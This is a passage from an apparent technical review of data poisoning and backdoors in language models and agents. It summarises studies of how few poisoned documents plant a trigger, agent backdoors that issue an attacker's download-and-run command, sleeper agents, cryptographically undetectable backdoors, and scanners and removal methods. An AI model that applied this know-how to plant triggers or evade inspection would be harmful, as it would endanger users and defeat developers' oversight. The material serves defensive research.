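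The poisoned examples included reasoning that explicitly acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate outside the training tasks fell to 1% or less. Someone reading the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, but only while it was happening.

An attacker with access to a model's weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour, and that advanced AI agents can detect such edits. In NIST's terms, such editing is model poisoning. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

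In the known cases where attackers put harmful model files on public hubs, the harm came from ordinary malicious code, not from anything the model had learned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) refers to files, reported in 2024, that ran such code as soon as a user loaded the model. Safer file formats and scanners address that problem, but they do not examine what a model has learned to do.

Poisoned data can also enter a data set without its publisher's knowledge. Developers sometimes train an agent on recordings of a stronger agent using real websites. If a page contains hidden instructions and the stronger agent follows them, the recording becomes an example for the new agent to copy.

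### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a data set. In the 3.3-million-image collection, they found one domain that had changed owners and begun to serve different pictures, but the new owner was a domain trader showing adverts. They found nothing malicious in a sample of altered sites from LAION-400M.

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, is a more likely case of deliberate poisoning. The sites publish huge numbers of articles but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. Seven of the ten cited articles from the network.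 A chatbot that cites an article probably found it through a web search, which does not change the model's weights. NewsGuard's audit did not test for an effect on training, which would require switching off web search and comparing models trained with and without the network's articles.

Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago that artists use to make small changes to their pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the pictures learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of object. In laboratory tests, its developers trained generators on altered pictures and found that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL drew in response to a particular word. The tests do not show that pictures posted by artists have got through a company's filters and damaged a commercial generator, and they did not cover language models.

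Other activists want to make chatbots less useful in general. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement that aims to do this by feeding misleading or corrupted material to future models. The movement's existence does not show that any of this material has entered a training set or made a model less reliable. The activists have a harder task than someone who wants to plant a single false claim, because in the earlier cases attacks on a model's overall accuracy usually needed a much larger share of the data.

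## How much poisoned text changes a language model

An attacker who plans to post comments or edit web pages needs to know how much poisoned text is enough. Researchers used to measure this as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which is a billion tokens for a model trained on a trillion. If an attack requires a fixed share of the data, it gets harder as training sets grow.

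Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots by fine-tuning on clean conversations and applying DPO. The attacker knew nothing about the models or this later training. Three of the four attacks survived the clean training. One made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared, and it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another used a trigger to make the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The third made the model favor certain products or false facts, and needed no trigger. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not survive the clean training, which included safe answers to harmful requests.

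The gibberish attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.001% of tokens, but not clearly at 0.0001%. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the attacker needed a certain share of the data or a certain number of poisoned tokens (here, between 100,000 and a million).

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by changing the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the best balance between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with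 each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, producing 72 models.

The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. Souly and colleagues considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when a text consists of improbable words, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

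The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poison rate

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the rate was 0.0035%. If the attacker had needed that share at every size, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

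Souly and colleagues found that the threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which is within the range from Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment.

A simple model of a backdoor suggests why clean text need not dilute the poison. In the traffic-sign example, a weight $v$ multiplied a signal $m(x)$ that is zero unless the trigger is present. If $s$ is the model's output and $\ell$ the loss, the gradient for $v$ is

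$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\, m(x)$$

This is zero for every document without the trigger, so no amount of clean text changes the value that the poison gave $v$. A real network uses the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can disturb a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of that disturbance.

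### Switching languages and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples that the training program processes before each change to the weights. They suspect that the weights have to change a certain number of times in response to poison, so crowding the examples into a few batches wastes some of them.

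Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The necessary poison rate thus fell from at least 5% to less than 0.1%. With $k$ poisoned examples in a data set of $n$, they fitted the formula

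$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

According to this formula, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success only from about 32 to 37. Both figures are below the observed 50 to 90, so the formula is a guide to the trend but not to the actual number. The number also depends on how the victim trains. In the smallest data set, taking steps 16 times as large cut it from 90 to 20.

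In a third test, a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and the amount of clean data again had little effect on the attack's success rate. The order of the examples did matter, because when all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attack's efficiency (how little poison it needs) from its persistence (how well it survives later training and other changes). The 250-document result concerns efficiency. Souly and colleagues measured it in models trained only to predict text, whereas companies train their models further before release.

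*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of persistence, fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing code with security flaws. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But Zhang and colleagues note that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. The study therefore did not show that someone who can only post text on the web could plant a backdoor that survives safety training.

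The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly during at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. How fast it faded depended on how Souly and colleagues had distributed the poison, but they found no clear pattern. Training against the behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. A hundred German questions with English answers cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero. The test was easy for the defender, who already knew that the backdoor involved German.

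### Backdoors in command-line agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from the pretraining data to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, all with clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

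In this black-box attack, the attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the model, the rest of the data or the later training. Hu and colleagues assumed that the documents got past any filters.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths appear in users' own requests, so the attacker does not have to do anything at test time, unlike with most backdoors.

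The table shows results after all three clean stages, with 0.1% of pretraining tokens poisoned. Except in the last column, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
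| File path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than it is in a single attempt, though an attacker may well get many chances. The rare string must have worked repeatedly on some prompts and almost never on the rest. If every attempt on every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

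Clean training left the backdoor in place and made it more effective. In the largest model, the file path triggered the backdoor on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. Before fine-tuning, the average was only 30%, because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests. The poisoned agents did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks. The paths in the test requests had not appeared in the poisoned data, so the agents must have learned the general pattern.

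The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects the requests as well as the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. Agents without poisoned training never issued the command in either case. The control tests on poisoned agents used other kinds of request, so they do not show how often a poisoned agent would issue the command when asked to set up software under a path without the company's name.

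### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The results in the table come from documents that looked like ordinary technical writing, such as change logs, manual pages or forum answers, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues compared these documents with demonstrations, which were imitation conversations where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The attacker did not know which conversation format the finished agent would use, so the demonstrations used 32 other formats.

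The stated rules worked far better. In the largest model, demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the file path and on none with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule is learned as a fact, which training in how to answer requests does little to correct. They did not test this explanation directly. The stated rules also appeared in 50 styles of document, compared with only 20 for the demonstrations, so greater variety may account for part of the difference.

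Demonstrations can work in some cases. Zhang and colleagues had also used imitation conversations in the wrong formats, and their gibberish backdoor survived. Producing gibberish is much easier to learn than reproducing an exact command in a suitable place.

### Number against share

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, all in the form of stated rules. With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command in any of the five tested combinations of model size and trigger. This does not necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues' results, because Hu and colleagues used shorter documents. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens (2,500 documents contained 500,000 tokens), so 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the dose that had failed to produce gibberish.

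A fairer comparison is their run with 2,500 documents, whose 500,000 tokens slightly exceed the amount that worked for gibberish. With the rare trigger string in the prompt, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, or 14 in 1,000, with 32 attempts at each. It never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger. But this was a single training run, and some agents in the main experiment had issued the command on up to 1.0% of trigger-free prompts by the same count, so the 1.4% is evidence of a faint backdoor at most. With 20 times as many documents, the figure fell to 0.8%, a drop Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs.

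A similar amount of poisoned text thus reliably produced gibberish in one study but almost no commands in the other. The second behaviour is harder to learn, and it also had to survive three stages of clean training. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these two causes. Hu and colleagues write that Souly and colleagues' backdoors also survived clean training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate this.

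It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for commands. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the command on 20.8% of prompts, while a 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens did so on 0.8%. This would suggest that share matters more, because larger models were easier to poison in the main experiment and, if only the number mattered, the larger model should have produced the command at least as often. But 1.7-billion-weight models with about ten times as many poisoned documents averaged only 4.0%. Results vary too much between runs for one run per setting to settle the question. The evidence that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents is strong for simple behaviours measured soon after the poisoning, but no one has shown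 that this holds for agents.

### Why studies disagree about model size

The main experiment trained models of three sizes on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the amount of poison does not explain why the larger models were easier to poison. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a preference between two companies, which faded most in their larger models during instruction tuning. The range of model sizes cannot explain the disagreement, because the two studies overlap at around a billion weights. The dose cannot explain it either, because Graf and colleagues' larger models had also trained on more poisoned text.

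One possible explanation is that clean training without the trigger does little to change a model's response to the trigger, while a general preference can shift along with everything else the model learns about answering questions. The form of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, which resemble demonstrations more than stated rules, and little of the effect of Hu and colleagues' demonstrations survived the clean stages either. The later training also differed, and practice in writing commands helps an agent express a backdoor that consists of a command.

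The trigger cannot be the whole explanation, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, preferences planted without a trigger survived fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion weights, with no clear trend by size. Of their four attacks, only the one that made models repeat their prompts became more effective in larger models. The studies also use different measures. Graf and colleagues count a small shift in the probabilities of two statements, whereas Hu and colleagues count only complete commands. To settle the matter, someone would have to plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger in models of several sizes and give them all the same later training.

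### Poison that never contains the behaviour

In all these attacks, the poisoned text contains the behaviour that the model learns, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that this is not necessary. They wanted a way for the owner of a data set to prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt $x$ and a secret reply $y$, both made of random tokens, and publishes neither. The poison is a different text $z$, chosen to maximise

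$$\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\Big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text. This is gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues used on images, with the secret exchange in place of the mislabelled target image. Words are harder to optimise than pixels because they cannot change by a small amount. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore adjusted the probability of each possible token at each position and then drew the poison from those probabilities.

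Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to change a language model's predictions. A prediction counted as a hit if the right token was among the model's 20 most probable next tokens, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the probability of getting as many hits as it did by chance was about $10^{-55}$. The effect was weaker in smaller models. Poison designed on a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes, and poison designed on larger models worked best.

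The attacker has to know the victim's general architecture and how it divides text into tokens, and must train a language model to use in designing the poison. The poison reads as nonsense, and a standard program for judging text quality rated all of it low, so ordinary filtering would probably remove it. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives later training.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

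Clean data had little effect on the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make an attack work that would otherwise fail. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to users with a certain first name. The lists contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up such a trait from unrelated data written by another copy of itself.

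When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on these 5,000 lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. The newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never when it didn't. The same number of training steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German, so extra training alone was not the cause. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

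In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a list of numbers and the user's name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues propose that training connects German mainly with the task, since the task is the more prominent feature, and nothing happens in a conversation about something else. Clean lists show the same task without any German influence, which leaves only the name. In their regression model of this process, the share of the trait that appears when a question contains the name is

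$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name.

Clarke and colleagues chose $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples, with $q = 0$, leaves it at 0.03. With plenty of matching clean data, $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding, although the formula describes fine-tuning and not pretraining. Some minimum amount of poison is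 still necessary, since with 100,000 clean lists, the model began to learn the backdoor only at about 500 poisoned ones.

The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7". The patch then made the classifier read other digits, which had never carried it in training, as 7 in only 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%.

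They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when the training set was the same size but four-fifths of its examples were honest answers under an ordinary instruction.

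These experiments used a digit classifier and two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Their results still show a weakness in checking a data set by training on suspicious parts of it separately. A developer who trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would have found that it answered every question in English.

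## What inspection and guarantees can do against poisoning

Screening training data can miss harmful examples, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). Someone who downloads a finished model, or pays another company to train one, may be able to inspect only the model, not the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection.

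The paper's example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. As with *BadNets*, checking the classifier's accuracy on ordinary cases would not reveal the backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

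In this work, a backdoor consists of two programs. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any given input slightly so that the model reverses its answer. The alteration can differ between inputs, unlike the fixed mark in *BadNets*.

Let $h$ be an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $A$ a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

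$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big|$$

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power as the security parameter $n$, which is roughly the length of the key, grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. With unlimited time, a defender might still find the backdoor.

Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the defender's access to the model, not the attacker's. A defender who can only query the model cannot detect a black-box undetectable backdoor. Even a defender who can read every weight cannot detect a white-box undetectable one.

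### A signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor triggered by a simple checksum. The company divides the input's numbers into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each, which sets whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. If every group passes, the backdoor takes over. An ordinary input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in $10^{30}$ for 100 groups, but the company can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits and use the backdoor too.

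A digital signature removes this weakness. The company creates a private signing key and a matching verification key. It can use the signing key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check the signature but cannot forge a new one, even after seeing many genuine signatures.

The company adds a signature checker to the original model $h$. The new model treats its input as a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

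$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To get the answer it wants, the company sets $y$ and writes the signature into the input. A common kind of signature is 512 bits long, so it could occupy the lowest brightness bit of 512 pixels in a photograph, and nobody would see it.

A defender who found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have forged a signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. Seeing other people's altered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

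A defender who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, even though they could not trigger it. Some checkers fit into a four-layer network, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that these look like part of a naturally trained network.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but the gradient of every loss is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would, however, notice that nothing had changed.

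### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and classifies by

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training program draws the directions $g_i$ and the shifts $b_i$ at random and never changes them. It learns only the output weights $w_i$.

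A dishonest company picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the directions $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which every $g_i \cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(z + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi z)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. The company does everything else honestly, running the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data.

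To detect this, a defender would have to notice that the directions line up unusually well with one unknown vector. Checking a single candidate for $k$ is easy, but there are far too many to check them all. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient test for such backdoors could also be used to solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional regular grid. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for a more common type of one-hidden-layer network relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a large, fully connected group of nodes planted in a random graph.

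The backdoor stays hidden even if the company hands over the training data and the random numbers it used. A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the right program on the right data, but the company could provide a valid proof and still have planted the backdoor. To prevent the attack, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure that they were truly random. The backdoor is easy to steal, however, because the company adds the same $k$ to every input it changes. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find $k$ by subtraction and add it to any other input.

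The result also affects defences against adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an honestly trained model.

These results don't prove that ordinary poisoned networks are undetectable. The dishonest company controls the finished model or the random numbers, and neither construction uses poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can find some of them. The white-box proofs also cover only networks whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values. Engineers usually train all the layers, and it is an open question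 whether such a backdoor would survive that.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, so 99 + 1 = 0, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 30 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 62. The program computes 30 + 62 = 92 and 45 − 62 = 83, and then 92 + 83 = 75, which equals 30 + 45 because the random number cancels out. The program almost never receives the original question, so an attacker who has falsified its answer to 30 + 45 gains almost nothing. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the result is correct more often than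 not, and the most common result over many repetitions with new random numbers is almost certainly correct.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number, when the true values are close to a linear function of $n$ inputs. The user wants a prediction at a point $x^*$, where the attacker may have corrupted the model. The method picks two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$, gets the model's predictions there, and extends the straight line through them to $x^*$. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

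The hard part is choosing the two points so that each, taken separately, is as random as a fresh input. An attacker who chooses $x^*$ then has no control over which points the method queries. The model is accurate on most fresh inputs, which the user can check beforehand with a small labelled sample.

The number of queries does not grow with $n$, while training a new linear model takes a number of examples at least proportional to $n$. However, the method loses precision. To guarantee a prediction within $\delta$ of the right one, the model's error on most inputs must be below $\delta/(20n)$. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 1$, the error must be below 0.0005. If the noise in the true values is harmless, a refined version of the method loses somewhat less precision.

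For some other problems, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, a different method produces a whole clean model. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh data to set the weight of each combination. The finished model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's answers at random points near the input. This works only if the random shifts are larger than the attacker's alteration, and an attacker who knows their size can make a larger alteration or corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood. The newer methods avoid this problem by querying the model at points across the whole input space. They assume nothing about the model except its measured accuracy, but they assume that the true answers follow a simple mathematical form. No such form is known for the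 labels of photographs or the next words of a text. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

### Finding backdoors in classifiers

Most attackers do not build their backdoors to satisfy a cryptographic definition, and practical detection methods look for the traces that ordinary poisoning leaves.

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, searches the training data for poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal features for every example with a given label. They find the direction in which those features vary most and remove the examples that lie furthest along it. In the earlier two-coordinate example, class A contained 100 honest points at (0, 0) and ten poisoned ones at (10, 40). Along the line between the two groups, the squared distance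 from the class mean is about 14 for the honest points and 1,405 for the poisoned ones. The method can fail if the poisoned examples do not stand out in this way.

Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network put every image into that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably the trigger. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such methods need access to the weights and a small set of clean data.

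A digit classifier has only ten classes to search, but a language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, and the attacker's intended reply may be many tokens long.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed this search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and in the backdoored models they examined, the poisoned examples leaked more readily than the clean ones. Their scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy or further training. It works in four steps:

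1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings.
2. Group similar outputs, and collect the pieces of text that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions, score how much it behaves like a trigger, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers drastically.

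The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L = a\,L_{\text{attn}} + b\,L_{\text{ent}} + c\,L_{\text{div}}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights, and a low total marks a likely trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the model connects the words of the question with the candidate. With a real trigger this connection is weak, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the reply is, and a trigger that forces a fixed reply makes it very predictable. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

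The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 45 models they had poisoned themselves and two they had downloaded. The trigger made a model either repeat a fixed hostile sentence or write insecure code.

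| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
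| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner missed six of the 47, either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because it ranked the trigger outside the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

The scanner can work without information about the attacker's goal, but its last step has to measure some kind of change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so other kinds of behaviour might need their own measures. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed replies, cannot examine models available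 only through an online service, and should be one defence among several.

All the tested triggers were fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the first step on a model whose trigger was a topic, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. This suggests that a model leaks much less about a trigger without fixed wording, although the full scanner, which prompts the model differently, was not tested here.

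Qin, Hua and colleagues also studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the information that the year is 2028. Their defender already knew what the backdoor did and wanted to find what triggered it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

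### Disarming a language model

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger does not necessarily show how to stop the behaviour the trigger causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It broke the models' internal activity down into simpler features. Some of these features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

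*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026), describes three new ways to disable a backdoor in a language model. One applies when a developer has fine-tuned a model by adding a small set of extra weights. It finds the directions in those weights through which the trigger acts and removes them without retraining. In experiments, this reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to less than 10%.

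Another method lets the model learn the backdoor during fine-tuning but steers it into a separate block, which the developer then switches off. In most tests across four model families and three kinds of attack, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%. This protects a developer who fine-tunes a model on suspect data, but not someone who receives a model that already has a backdoor.

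The remaining method is for defenders who know neither the trigger nor its effect and have no clean copy of the model. They make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and look for components that all of these backdoors use. After suppressing those components, they fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its abilities. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues also plant known backdoors. They observed that these cluster inside the model with the unknown ones, so fine-tuning against the known backdoors can remove both.

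Both approaches assume that the attacker's backdoor works much like the defender's. This may be true of most backdoors that come from poisoned data, but an attacker who controls all of training could look for one that works differently. A low attack success rate after treatment is evidence only about the attacks that were tested.

### Guarantees from voting

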